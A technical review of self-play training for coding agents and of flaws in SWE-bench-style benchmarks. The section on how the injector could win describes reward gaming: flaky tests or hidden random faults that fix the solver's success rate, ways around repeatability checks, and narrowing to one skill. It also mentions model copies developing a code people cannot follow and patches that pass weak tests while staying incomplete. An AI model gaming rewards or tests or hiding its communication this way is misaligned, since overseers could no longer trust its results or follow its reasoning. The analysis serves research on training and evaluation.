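The injector gets its highest reward when the solver repairs a bug in exactly one of eight attempts, but it can't reliably produce that outcome. If each attempt independently has a one-in-eight chance of success, all eight fail about 34% of the time. The injector then gets −0.8 instead of 0.775, and its average reward for such a bug is only about 0.16. The average is highest, at about 0.37, when the solver has a 26% chance of repairing the bug on each attempt. Bugs of this difficulty also suit the solver's training, because about nine in ten groups of eight attempts will contain both a success and a failure.

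The formula comes from *Absolute Zero*, where a task earns the proposer 0 if the solver always or never succeeds, and 1 − s otherwise. Multiplying those values by 1.8 and subtracting 0.8 gives the injector's rewards, so both formulas rank valid tasks in the same order. They differ in the penalty for invalid tasks. In Self-play SWE-RL, an invalid bug scores only 0.2 less than one the solver never repairs, while the best bug scores 1.575 more than one the solver never repairs. *Absolute Zero* gives invalid tasks −0.5 or −1, a much larger penalty relative to the difference between good and useless tasks.

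Both roles share one set of weights, and sessions from both train it. The team uses the variant of GRPO from *CWM*, the report on Meta's Code World Model. Like SWE-Master's variant, it doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Suppose four injection attempts in one repository produce an invalid bug, a bug that is never repaired, a bug repaired in one of eight attempts and a bug repaired in seven of eight. Their rewards are −1, −0.8, 0.775 and −0.575. The variant weights the average reward by session length, so if the sessions are equally long, the average is −0.4 and the advantages are −0.6, −0.4, +1.175 and −0.175. Training therefore makes the third session more likely and the other three less likely.

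### Old fixes make good bugs

The team compared three sets of instructions for the injector. The first only asked for bugs and gave the worst results. The injector tended to make superficial one-line changes, such as turning `var = 0` into `var = 1`, and repairing these teaches the solver very little. The second worked better. It told the injector to remove large pieces of code, or whole files, while keeping the project runnable, so the solver had to rebuild the missing functions from the surrounding code and the tests.

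The best version chose at random between removal and a third approach, which uses the project's history. The injector searches the git log for past fixes, using words such as "fix", "crash" and "error". It then undoes one or more of them in the current code by restoring an entire old file or only a few lines. It may also make small compatibility repairs, for instance where somebody has since renamed a function. It might find and undo the username fix this way.

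Undoing an old fix in current code avoids much of the trouble of getting old commits to run, because the injector never has to install the old version. But the old bug may no longer fit the surrounding code, which is why the compatibility repairs are needed.

The method therefore still uses software-evolution data. It needs no issues or pull requests, but its best results came from bugs in the commit history that developers had made and fixed. The team did not test the history approach without removal, so the improvement may come from more realistic bugs or simply from having two kinds of bug instead of one.

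### What the experiment found

Training started from Code World Model after supervised fine-tuning but before its own final stage of reinforcement learning. The main run used 512 H100 GPUs, 448 to run the agents and 64 to update the model. It lasted 150 steps and trained on about 2.5 billion tokens.

With one attempt per issue, the model gained 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified (about 52 more issues out of 500) and 7.8 points on SWE-bench Pro (about 57 more out of 731). When both models attempt the same issues, the standard error of the difference on SWE-bench Verified is around 2 points, so chance is very unlikely to explain the 10.4-point gain. Both benchmarks describe their tasks in ordinary language. The model never saw such descriptions during self-play, so at least some of what it learned from restored tests carried over to bug reports.

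As a baseline, the team trained the same model with ordinary reinforcement learning in the same containers and gave it real issue descriptions, the fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests, and scripts to run them. Self-play scored higher than the baseline on both benchmarks throughout training. The team concludes that tasks the model makes for itself provide a richer learning signal than tasks made by people.

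The history of the starting model weakens this conclusion. The team chose the checkpoint because it "has not been influenced by RL", but this is true only in a narrow sense. According to *CWM*, Meta trained an earlier version with reinforcement learning on real issues, then fine-tuned the original model again on the best successful sessions. Over three main rounds of this, the resolve rate after fine-tuning rose from 30% to 37% and then 43%. The final set of sessions went into the fine-tuning data for the checkpoint that self-play started from. Without such sessions, the fine-tuned model resolved hardly any issues because it kept making formatting mistakes.

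The checkpoint had therefore already learned, by imitation, from reinforcement learning on human issues. The baseline gave it more practice of that kind, probably on many of the same issues, while self-play gave it a new kind of practice. The experiment shows that self-play can add to what such a model has learned from human issues, but not whether self-play would also outperform the baseline when starting from a model without this preparation.

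Adding the 10.4-point gain to the 43% puts the model's final score at roughly 53%, close to the 53.9% that Code World Model reached after its full reinforcement learning on issues, mathematics and programming contests. This is only an estimate, because the checkpoint's fine-tuning also included other data.

Two other groups have since run versions of Self-play SWE-RL as baselines for their own methods. Xiao, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Socratic-SWE*, trained a much smaller model for three rounds on 36,000 tasks. Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-growth*, started from 101 real issues and ran two rounds of self-play after an initial round of imitating a stronger model.

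| Run | Starting model | Benchmark | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Code World Model, 32 billion parameters | SWE-bench Verified | +10.4 points |
| Original | Code World Model, 32 billion parameters | SWE-bench Pro | +7.8 points |
| *Socratic-SWE* | Qwen3.5-9B | SWE-bench Verified | 42.6% → 47.0% |
| *SWE-growth* | Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B-Instruct | SWE-bench Pro | 27.7% → 29.1% |

The gain in *SWE-growth* is about as large as the standard deviation between its evaluation runs, and 0.5 of its 1.4 points came from the initial imitation. Neither result refutes the original, because both come from papers that propose a competing method, and the models, training tasks and number of attempts per bug differ. Code World Model had also trained in the same containers that the original experiment used. But the smaller gains suggest that this method would not typically improve a model by 10 points.

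### Which parts of the loop matter

The team also trained each role separately and measured the average result over the 1,231 issues in the two benchmarks. A model trained only on planting bugs got worse at resolving issues. A model trained only on repairing bugs did worse than the full method, even though the team took its bugs from earlier self-play runs and removed any that were duplicate, invalid or unsolvable.

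The team attributes the advantage over repair-only training to the steady supply of new bugs, which change as the model changes. It also argues that planting bugs is useful practice, since the injector has to understand what the tests cover and how to break the code meaningfully. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, because the repair-only model had neither the new bugs nor the practice of planting them. Freezing the injector while it continued to produce new bugs would help tell them apart.

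Another ablation removed the solve rate from the injector's reward, where it is supposed to keep the bugs at the right difficulty. The injector then got +1 for any bug that passed the checks and −1 for any other. The change made almost no difference.

The team suspects that the solve rate is too noisy to learn from. The injector may work through a long session to plant a bug and then get one number, based on eight attempts, which doesn't show what made the bug hard or easy. Bugs that are too easy or too hard waste computation more than they harm the solver. The injector still changes without this feedback because it shares its weights with the solver.

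The model sets its own tasks, but the reward ablation gives little sign that it learned to set better ones from the solver's results. The comparison with repair-only training leaves recursive self-improvement possible, but the ablation counts against the most obvious mechanism for it.

Concentrating on the projects that the benchmarks use did not help either. The team ran self-play on only 23 containers from the two benchmarks, using versions of the code from before any of the test issues. This did no better than training on a larger number of unrelated repositories, probably because 23 projects contain too few kinds of problem.

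### The word "superintelligent"

The argument behind the title is that well-tested human bug fixes are limited in number, and a model that learns only from these may never become much better than the people who wrote them. A model that sets its own problems can keep making them harder as it improves. The abstract presents the method as a first step towards systems that "exceed human capabilities in understanding, modifying, and creating software from scratch".

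The experiment shows that a model can get useful practice from bugs it plants itself, which could relieve the shortage of tasks. But it could not have shown superhuman programming, because both benchmarks consist of problems that human developers had already solved, and a model with a perfect score would only match their fixes on those tests.

The tasks also depend on human work. Every first-order bug starts from code that people wrote, and restoring that code fixes it. This doesn't strictly limit difficulty, since rebuilding a deleted module from its tests could be harder than writing it was for a developer who knew its purpose. But the model is rewarded for reproducing behaviour that the original developers wanted, and it never has to write software that nobody has written before.

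An early version of the abstract said the method needed no "human-labeled issues or tests". The ICML version more accurately says "test commands" instead of "tests". It also says that test-suite improvements "proposed by the agent" specify the bugs. But the published instructions tell the injector to delete or weaken existing tests, so the "improvement" the solver sees mostly restores what developers had written. The injector could do little in a repository without good tests.

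The containers depend on the developers too. *CWM* describes how Meta built more than 35,000 of them in two ways. In one, an agent read each project's documentation and tried to get a significant number of its tests to pass. In the other, a program ran the project's GitHub Actions workflows, the automated build instructions that its developers maintain. The injector has to work out a test command itself, but it works in a container already set up to run tests.

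The largest human contribution is in the pretrained model. Before fine-tuning, Code World Model had trained on 13 trillion tokens, about 5,200 times the 2.5 billion tokens of self-play. The earlier data included material from GitHub pull requests and 3 million recorded agent sessions. In 55% of those sessions the agent worked on a real issue, and in 45% on a bug that a program had planted by deleting or altering code. The model had therefore trained on well over a million attempts to repair artificial bugs before it planted any, whereas AlphaZero started from random play.

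The method is still useful for training coding agents, since repositories with tests are common and pretrained models are available, but it extends human work instead of replacing it. Whether it could eventually go beyond that work depends on what happens when self-play runs for much longer than 150 steps. In its analysis, the team warns that a sufficiently capable injector could earn its best reward from bugs that teach the solver nothing. In practice, training became unstable well before that point. The model began to produce gibberish, even though the algorithm in *CWM* includes a filter against it, and the team could not scale the method further.

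## Why self-play stalls or drifts, and what has been tried

In Self-play SWE-RL, the injector gets the highest reward for bugs that the solver repairs only occasionally, whether or not the solver learns anything from them. Bugs of this difficulty are often useful practice, but an injector can also find some that the solver learns little from.

### The difficulty that pays best

Let p be the solver's chance of repairing a given bug on any one attempt, and G the number of attempts. Let a be the penalty for a valid bug that the solver always or never repairs, which was 0.8 in the experiment. A valid bug that the solver repairs in some other fraction s of its attempts earns 1 − (1 + a)s. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* writes the average reward as a sum over every possible number of successes and plots it. The sum also has a short closed form, which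 is not in the paper and is derived here.

If s = 1, the expression 1 − (1 + a)s already equals −a, so s = 0 is the only exception. There the expression would give 1, but the injector receives −a, which is 1 + a less. All G attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^G, and the average of s is p. The average reward is therefore

```
R(p) = 1 − (1 + a)·p − (1 + a)·(1 − p)^G
     = 1 − (1 + a)·[p + (1 − p)^G]
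```

This is highest when the bracket is smallest. The derivative of the bracket is 1 − G(1 − p)^(G−1), which is zero at

```
p* = 1 − G^(−1/(G−1))
```

For G = 8, the best target is about 0.26. The penalty a changes the size of the reward but not the target.

The team reads the target off its plot as "around 0.2". That is slightly low, but the difference in reward is small because the curve is nearly flat at the top. The average reward is 0.34 at p = 0.2 and 0.37 at p = 0.26, while the reward for a single bug has a standard deviation of about 0.44. Telling the two averages apart reliably would take well over a thousand bugs of each difficulty. This fits the team's finding that the solve rate made almost no difference as a training signal.

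The target also falls as the number of attempts rises, from 0.37 with four attempts to 0.17 with 16 and 0.06 with 64. More attempts measure a bug's difficulty more accurately, but under this formula they also push the injector towards harder bugs.

### How the injector could win without teaching anything

The team considers what a far more capable injector might do, such as making the solver's success a matter of chance. If the injector controls the tests, it can write one that passes a fixed share of the time, whatever the solver does. If it controls only the code, it can add a fault that appears at random and make the whole program too obscure for the solver to find the fault. Either way, the injector gets its best average reward and the solver has nothing to learn. The team also describes how the injector could get around some obvious countermeasures, such as requiring the tests to give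 repeatable results.

The injector could also keep planting one kind of bug and adjust only the difficulty. If the solver succeeds at a certain kind of repair 70% of the time, a task that chains four such repairs gives it a 24% chance of success, close to the best target. If practice raises its success on each repair to 90%, a chain of 13 brings the chance back to 25%. The injector can keep the task this hard without planting a different kind of bug, so the solver may improve at only one skill.

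This narrowing can be hard to notice. *R-Diverse* (2026) points out that a system checking for variety only within the current batch may return to the same tasks in later rounds. A system that compares wording may count two problems as different even though they require the same reasoning. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) found that self-play on reasoning problems stagnated early and that standard measures of diversity failed to detect it.

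Chess and Go don't have this problem because one player's gain is the other's loss. A player does better only by exploiting a real weakness in the opponent's play, and the opponent can respond only by playing better. An injector, by contrast, gets its highest reward when the solver succeeds about a quarter of the time. Once the injector can guarantee that rate, it gains nothing by changing, and the solver may be unable to do better.

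The team therefore advises against playing this game to its end. It recommends basing the bugs on a large, varied set of real repositories and keeping the injector close to its written instructions. The injector can still learn to pass the validity checks and roughly judge difficulty.

The team also advises against using self-play to improve a model's natural language unless training continues on current human language. Two copies of a model can develop a code that works perfectly between them but that people can't follow. They may also learn to cooperate in ways that fail with people. In the ultimatum game, for example, one player proposes how to split some money and the other can reject it, leaving both with nothing. Purely self-interested players accept any positive offer, but people often reject offers they consider unfair.

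This advice is hard to reconcile with the paper's ambition. AlphaZero became superhuman by exploiting the rules of its games as fully as possible, but the team recommends far less exploitation here. The danger is still theoretical, since the experiment gave no sign that the injector had found either strategy. The team suggests that even a superintelligent injector might not find the best strategies if it didn't know it was in such a game.

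Experiments indicate that the validity checks matter. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) trained one role to propose short programs and another to predict their output, using seven combinations of rewards and checks. It repeated the experiment in a small artificial language to rule out effects specific to Python. Removing the check that controlled which tasks entered training caused irreversible collapse under every reward design. Self-play SWE-RL kept its checks when the team removed the solve rate from the reward, which may help explain why that change did so little harm.

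### Bugs that nobody would write

A bug can pass every check and still not resemble a programmer's mistake. *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (Choi, Kaya and colleagues, 2026) studied this with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a small coding model. In its version of self-play, the model edits a correct Python function so that it fails its tests, then tries four times to repair it. For creating the bug, the model earns 1 if some repair attempts succeed and others fail, −0.2 if all four have the same result, and −1 if the bug is invalid. Unlike the reward in Self-play SWE-RL, this one doesn't favour harder bugs among those with mixed results.

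To test whether the practice carried over, they built a benchmark in which each of 127 programming tasks comes in four broken versions. In one, people planted a bug in a correct solution, and in another, people edited a failed solution by GPT-5-mini. The other two are failed solutions by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct and gpt-oss-20b.

During self-play, the model steadily improved at repairing bugs it had introduced, but its benchmark scores rose and then fell. They fell most on the two versions of the benchmark that people had worked on. Choi and colleagues call this distribution drift. The tests confirm that an edit breaks the program, but the reward doesn't require the edit to resemble a real mistake.

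Their remedy, anchored self-play, uses 900 reference bugs, a quarter from each source. Some of these replace generated bugs in the solver's training. They also change the injector's reward:

```
reward = difficulty reward + 0.2 × clip(similarity − running average)
```

To measure similarity, a separate model converts each edit into a list of numbers, and a program compares the new edit with the five closest reference edits. Because the running average is subtracted, a bug earns a bonus only if it is more realistic than the average of the injector's recent bugs.

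| Source of the bug | Original model | Self-play | Anchored self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted by people | 58.3% | 63.7% | 65.0% |
| Model's solution, edited by people | 30.8% | 31.5% | 37.0% |
| Failed solution by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 7.1% | 8.7% | 21.3% |
| Failed solution by gpt-oss-20b | 7.0% | 12.6% | 21.3% |
| Average | 25.8% | 29.1% | 36.1% |

Each part of the remedy adds little on its own. Mixing in reference bugs raises the self-play average to 29.5%, and the similarity bonus raises it to 30.9%, but using both raises it to 36.1%. Mixing in as few as 50 reference bugs still helped.

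These results are better evidence that anchoring helps than that ordinary self-play drifts. On bugs planted by people, where the drift was supposed to be worst, ordinary self-play scores 63.7%, which still beats the original model, and anchoring adds only one or two more repairs. Most of anchoring's gain comes from bugs made by language models, which supplied half of the reference set. However, a separate test examined whether the drift occurs because the roles share weights. Giving each role its own weights did not prevent the drift, and ordinary self-play scored only 31.7% on bugs planted by people. The two scores would be consistent if the 63.7% came from a checkpoint saved before the decline and the 31.7% from a later one.

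Self-play SWE-RL should be less exposed to drift because its injector removes real code or undoes real fixes. Choi and colleagues accept that such restrictions help but argue that they limit the variety of bugs. Restrictions also don't always work. When they allowed the injector only a fixed set of changes to the program's structure, the average fell to 23.4%, below the original model's. These results cover single functions, and nobody has shown that the same drift occurs with bugs that span a repository.

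### Building tasks from the agent's own failures

Even realistic bugs are poor practice if the solver already handles them well. Socratic-SWE, by Xiao and colleagues, chooses which bugs to plant based on the solver's past mistakes. A second model, Qwen3.6-27B, reads records of successful and failed sessions and writes short notes that the paper calls skills. Each note describes a pattern, when it applies and what steps to take.

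One note concerns OAuthLib, a Python library that helps programs log in to other services. The solver had often confused parameters of the same type, so the note suggests planting bugs that swap two similar web addresses, `verification_uri` and `verification_uri_complete`. The same model plants and repairs the bugs, and its prompt includes these notes when it plants them.

Xiao and colleagues also replaced the solve-rate reward. From the solver's attempts at a new bug, they estimate the direction in which training on it would move the model's weights. They compare this with the average direction for 100 trusted validation tasks that the model never trains on:

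```
injector's reward = validity × cos(direction from this bug, direction from validation tasks)
```

Validity is 1 or 0. The cosine is 1 if the two directions are the same, 0 if they are unrelated, and negative if training on the bug would hurt performance on the validation tasks.

They compared this method with their own version of Self-play SWE-RL, starting both from Qwen3.5-9B and training on 12,000 tasks per round. The scores are for SWE-bench Verified:

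| Round | Socratic-SWE | Self-play SWE-RL |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 42.6% | 42.6% |
| 1 | 46.2% | 44.2% |
| 2 | 48.4% | 45.8% |
| 3 | 50.4% | 47.0% |
| 4 | 51.6% | 47.8% |
| 5 | 52.0% | 48.0% |

The lead after three rounds is 3.4 points, or 17 issues. The standard error is about 2 points, so this result alone could be luck. The same comparison on SWE-bench Pro gives a lead of 16 issues out of 731, which makes luck less likely.

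The lead depends on both changes. Without the notes, the model scores 46.2% after three rounds. It scores 47.4% with the notes but a reward of one minus the solve rate, which, like the reward in Self-play SWE-RL, favors harder bugs among those of intermediate difficulty. Xiao and colleagues explain that many bugs are hard for irrelevant reasons, such as depending on the obscure internals of a library. The solver may occasionally fix these by luck without learning anything it can use elsewhere.

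The validation tasks introduce their own bias, because the injector is rewarded more for bugs that teach similar things to those tasks. This bias is more useful when the tasks represent the work the agent will eventually do. The direction is also only a rough estimate. When Xiao and colleagues calculated it twice from separate attempts at the same 100 tasks, the two results correlated at 0.61.

Both methods had nearly stopped improving by the fifth round. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to the fixed set of repositories, in which new bugs increasingly repeat old ones.

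### When most bugs give no signal

SWE-growth first counted how many planted bugs its model could learn from. Liang and colleagues used source tasks in Go, Python, TypeScript and JavaScript, and gave the student model four attempts at each bug. Of 63 groups of attempts, 47 failed every time, three succeeded every time and 13 had mixed results. The 50 groups without mixed results, or 79%, gave GRPO no difference in outcomes to learn from.

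Extra attempts help only a little. In a later test with the models and bugs held fixed, 49% of groups contained both successes and failures after four attempts, and 55% did after eight. Training can also reduce the number of these mixed groups. In one experiment in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026), the solver soon gave nearly the same answer on every attempt. It then solved most problems either every time or never, and the problem-setting role, which earned nothing in either case, had no signal left to learn from. A different training objective kept the solver's answers varied.

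SWE-growth adds a stronger model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, as a teacher whose weights never change. It solved 17 of the 47 failed tasks at least once in four attempts, and nine of them at least twice. The method uses its results in these ways:

- If the student fails every attempt and the teacher succeeds in at least half, the student imitates the teacher's successful sessions.
- If the student has mixed results after this imitation and the teacher does better, the student trains on the task with GRPO.
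- The injector earns a reward if its bug qualifies for either kind of training.

The table shows SWE-bench Pro scores averaged over three evaluation runs. Round 0 is a short stage of imitating Kimi K3, another strong model.

| Method | Start | Round 0 | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play SWE-RL | 27.7% | 28.2% | 28.6% | 29.1% |
| Self-play SWE-RL with the teacher | 27.7% | 28.4% | 29.2% | 29.9% |
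| SWE-growth | 27.7% | 28.5% | 30.2% | 31.7% |

Choosing tasks by comparing student and teacher added 1.8 points over a simpler use of the same teacher. Imitating a teacher on about 6,800 tasks, with no self-play, reached 30.8%, so the advantage of self-play on this benchmark is small. The advantage is clearer on TerminalBench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks that none of the models trained on. The imitating model's score fell from 11.0% to 9.8%, while SWE-growth's rose to 17.2%.

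Gains of this size are surprising after so little training. In round 1, the student learned by imitating 36 examples in five updates, then trained on nine mixed groups in nine updates. The learning rate was a twentieth of that in the two studies above. Liang and colleagues report that SWE-growth's lead over self-play with the teacher is statistically significant, but their test compares evaluation runs, not repeated training runs. Repeating the training from the start would give more convincing evidence.

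Training the injector with rewards also raised the share of its bugs that the student repaired in all four attempts from 8.7% to 24.0%, even though the injector gets no reward for those bugs. Its reward often requires the teacher to succeed, so training may have pushed it towards easier bugs in general.

### Why the small replications settle little

SWE-growth's version of Self-play SWE-RL gained far less than the original experiment, but the two runs differ in almost every respect:

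| | Original experiment | SWE-growth's version |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Code World Model, 32 billion parameters | Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B-Instruct |
| Preparation | Extensive fine-tuning on agent sessions, including some from earlier reinforcement learning | 12 steps of imitating Kimi K3 |
| Source material | A large collection of containers | 101 issues from 92 repositories |
| Attempts per bug | Usually 8 | 4 |
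| Length | 150 steps on about 2.5 billion tokens | Two rounds after the initial imitation |
| Gain on SWE-bench Pro | 7.8 points | 1.4 points |

The reason is more likely the amount of training than the number of attempts, which probably isn't the cause because a repeat with eight attempts per bug scored almost the same, at 29.2%. The original used 512 GPUs, whereas the version with a teacher needed only about 41 minutes of training over all its rounds. Xiao and colleagues trained on far more bugs than SWE-growth did, and their version gained 3.4 points on SWE-bench Pro, from 17.2% to 20.7%. But they used a smaller and weaker model, so this doesn't isolate the effect of training either.

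A fairer test than either replication would start each method from the original checkpoint, with the same containers, compute budget and tuning effort.

### Does outside help still count as self-improvement?

A stronger teacher supplies abilities the student lacks. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scores 38.5% on SWE-bench Pro, and the student never catches up, even after more rounds, so SWE-growth is partly an efficient way to copy a stronger model. Liang and colleagues also tried a teacher slightly weaker than the student, Qwen3.5-9B. On 688 issues that all the models completed, the student rose from 195 solved to 208, while the teacher solved 192. Here the student could combine its own strengths with the teacher's, but the gain is only 13 issues, and agents often solve different issues from one run to the next.

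Xiao and colleagues' validation set contains no solutions for the model to copy, so the model still learns from its own attempts. But people chose the tasks used to measure progress, and those tasks influence every bug the injector plants. Having a second model write the notes matters less, since the final score was 49.8% instead of 50.4% when Qwen3.5-9B wrote its own. Socratic-SWE therefore has a better claim to be self-improvement than SWE-growth, in the limited sense that a model makes its own exercises towards a goal that people have set.

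Recursive self-improvement would also require the gains to continue without new outside material. Socratic-SWE levelled off on a fixed set of repositories. SWE-growth levelled off at 32.0% with 101 source issues, 32.6% with 400 and 33.3% with 1,000, so adding human-written issues raised the plateau slightly when further rounds of self-play did not. On TerminalBench, however, the run with 1,000 issues reached only 16.1%, below the 17.5% reached with 101.

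## Whether the benchmark gains are real

Nearly every gain in the last five sections is a rise in the resolve rate on SWE-bench Verified or SWE-bench Pro. A higher rate means only that more of a model's patches passed the tests. On September 1, 2026, Vals AI's now-archived *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard ranked Claude Opus 5 first with 97.0% and DeepSeek V4 Pro second with 96.4%. Those scores are suspiciously high, because at least 82 of the 500 issues have tests or descriptions so faulty that OpenAI considers them extremely difficult or impossible to solve. If Vals AI ran all 500 issues with the original tests, Claude Opus 5 failed only 15, so it passed at least 67 of those 82.

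### Tests that reject correct fixes

The count of 82 comes from an audit in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). OpenAI took the 138 issues that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 runs and had at least six engineers review each one. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of them. That rate can't be applied to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited only issues that had given a model trouble, where faulty tests are most likely. For the full set, the audit establishes a minimum of 82 in 500, or 16.4%. It provides little evidence about the opposite fault, tests that are too weak, because models pass those issues easily and few would have been included.

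In 49 of the 82 issues, code passes the tests only if it matches details of the developers' own solution. One test for the code checker pylint, for example, imports a function called `get_annotation`, which is not mentioned in the issue. In another 26, the tests check behaviour not requested in the issue. One pull request to the mathematics library SymPy fixed three bugs, and its tests cover all three, but the task description includes only one. The other seven issues have miscellaneous faults.

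OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but then audited it too and withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter screened the 731 public tasks and flagged 286. Agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and human engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI's overall estimate of about 30% therefore applies to the whole benchmark, though it excludes any faults the filter missed. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong about a separate audit of every task, puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15 to 24%.

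Models can still pass some broken tasks. The best pass rate OpenAI reports for SWE-bench Pro is 80.3%, or 587 tasks. At least 105 of those must be tasks the engineers called broken, because they called only 482 tasks not broken. Some broken tasks have tests so thin that an incomplete fix passes. The engineers named this as the main fault in about 69 tasks, and the agents did so in about 30.

Overly strict tests do less damage to training experiments than to leaderboards. If 82 of 500 issues are impossible both before and after training, they lower the measured gain. A gain of 10.4 points over all 500 would be 12.4 points over the other 418. Weak tests are more worrying, since a model can raise its score by getting better at writing incomplete fixes that pass them.

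### Models that have seen the answers

A model that has memorized the developers' fix can pass a test that requires a name the issue never mentions. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 issues that looked almost impossible. In one of them, Django's tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue does not specify. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1 and decided to implement it.

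To look for more cases, OpenAI used GPT-5 to prompt three models about every issue for up to 15 turns, varying the prompts. All three could reproduce details of some fixes, including the one for the username bug. Given only the identifier `django__django-11099`, Gemini 3 Flash produced the change from `$` to `\Z` in both validators, with the right line numbers. Its version of the bug report proposed the pattern that Django merged, which starts with `^`. Grosse's actual report had proposed one starting with `\A`, so the model had apparently memorized the fix better than the report.

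OpenAI published examples of models reproducing benchmark issues from memory, but not how many issues each model could reproduce, so we can't subtract the effect of memorization from a score. The three models were also commercial, while most of the training experiments start from open models. In a before-and-after comparison, anything the starting model had memorized can affect both scores, but training might make the model better at using it. Excluding the benchmark's repositories from the training tasks, as Wei and colleagues did, would not prevent that.

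One remedy is to test on issues newer than the model. SWE-rebench, a leaderboard from the Nebius group that built the training set of the same name, adds new Python issues every month. Andriushchenko (2026) reports that it had 860 tasks in June. The table shows selected results for the 57 issues from February 2026, taken from the leaderboard that spring.

| Model or product | Resolved, one attempt | Resolved at least once in five |
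|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 65.3% | 70.2% |
| GPT-5.2 (medium effort) | 64.4% | 73.7% |
| GLM-5 | 62.8% | 70.2% |
| Cursor with Composer 2 | 58.0% | 68.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 54.4% | 63.2% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 53.7% | 63.2% |
| Devstral-Small-2 | 38.9% | 63.2% |

The last two models have nearly the same published scores on SWE-bench Verified, 69.2% and 68.0%, but are 15 points apart here. Exposure to the older benchmark might explain this, but so might differences in scaffold and context length. The sample is also very small, at 57 issues. The leaderboard lists a standard error of 0.66 points for Claude Opus 4.6, which covers only variation between repeated runs on the same issues. A rough calculation from the model's results puts the standard error from the choice of issues at about 6 points.

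Fresh issues also become a less reliable test over time, because later models may have trained on them. The leaderboard includes a version of GPT-5.4 dated March 5, after the February issues appeared, and marks such results as possibly contaminated.

The Nebius training run is more informative, because Golubev and colleagues tested the same checkpoints on old and new issues. The gain from the second stage did not carry over to the new issues. But the first-stage model scored about as well on new issues (36.5% on those from May) as on the old benchmark (35.7%), so there is no sign that its large early gain came from memorization.

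In *Harness or Model?*, Arjmandi (2026) used private code instead. The suite has 179 tasks from four company codebases and 77 programming-contest problems published after the models' training cutoffs. With one attempt per task, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 54.3% and GPT-5.5 solved 58.2%. These rates are far below the best models' scores on SWE-bench Verified, but part of the difference may come from the tests. The tests for about 30 of the private tasks depend on exact internal names, a fault OpenAI also found in the public benchmarks.

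### Patches that pass but that maintainers would refuse

A patch can pass fair tests and still be unacceptable to the project's maintainers. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the AI evaluation organisation METR paid four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest to review 296 patches by five models for 95 issues from SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch. METR told them that the patches had passed automated tests and asked them not to object if a patch lacked new tests.

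Reviewers disagree even about good patches. When METR mixed in 47 of the developers' own fixes, which the projects had already merged, the maintainers accepted only 68%. METR therefore divides each model's merge rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would get 50%. After this adjustment, the merge rate was on average 24.2 points below the test score, with a standard error of 2.7, compared with 34.9 points below before it. The 68% is uncertain by about 7 points because it is based on only 47 patches, but a somewhat different figure would not close the gap.

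Some rejections concerned style or the project's conventions. In others, the patch broke other code or did not properly fix the bug, so the tests had missed a functional error. Agents could not revise their patches after the review, as a human contributor would, so METR does not claim that they cannot write acceptable code. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and the gap may differ for 2026 models.

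METR also checked 31 patches that had failed the tests, on 27 issues, and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid fix. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit, but the samples differed. OpenAI selected issues that a strong model kept failing, while METR's sample included failures by much weaker models, which presumably made more ordinary mistakes. Maintainers also apply a stricter standard and may refuse a patch that works.

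This gap matters for reinforcement learning because a reward based only on tests ignores whether a maintainer would accept the code. Training could therefore raise the resolve rate faster than the merge rate. METR found weak evidence of this across models. Merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the difference is no longer statistically significant when METR counts only models that set a record on release.

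SWE-bench also doesn't measure what happens to a patch later. Each task starts from code that the project's developers have maintained and ends once the tests have run. An agent never has to build on its own earlier patches, so its score doesn't suffer if it makes the code harder to change. ProgramBench is closer to extended work, since the agent has to write a whole program that behaves like an existing one. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang et al., 2026) reports ProgramBench scores of 52.3 out of 100 for Qwen3.7-Max and 52.8 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, both with Claude Code as the scaffold. But each task is still a single job in a single session, so the benchmark doesn't test whether an agent can maintain the program over the following year.

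### The same model in another scaffold

On the public SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, Hu and colleagues found a 19.4-point gap between the best and worst scaffolds for one model. The gap between Claude models in one scaffold was 22.8 points, so changing the scaffold affected the score almost as much as changing the model.

Hu and colleagues then ran ten open-weight models on 300 tasks from SWE-bench Pro in two scaffolds, the minimal mini-SWE-agent and the more elaborate OpenCode. Qwen3-Max scored about 6 points higher in OpenCode, but the stronger Qwen3.7-Max scored only 2.7 points higher. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 34.3% in OpenCode and 33.7% in mini-SWE-agent, a difference of two tasks. They conclude that strong models depend less on the scaffold when fixing bugs. On ProgramBench, however, they found that only the strongest models consistently benefited from OpenCode.

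An average can also hide large differences between tasks. Arjmandi ran Claude Opus 4.8 on 80 tasks, and it scored 48.8% in Anthropic's scaffold and 50.0% in a neutral one. But Anthropic's scaffold was 9.0 points behind on repository tasks and 23.7 points ahead on contest problems. Arjmandi chose this split after seeing the results and treats it as a pattern for others to test. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) reports that which scaffold is better can also depend on the model.

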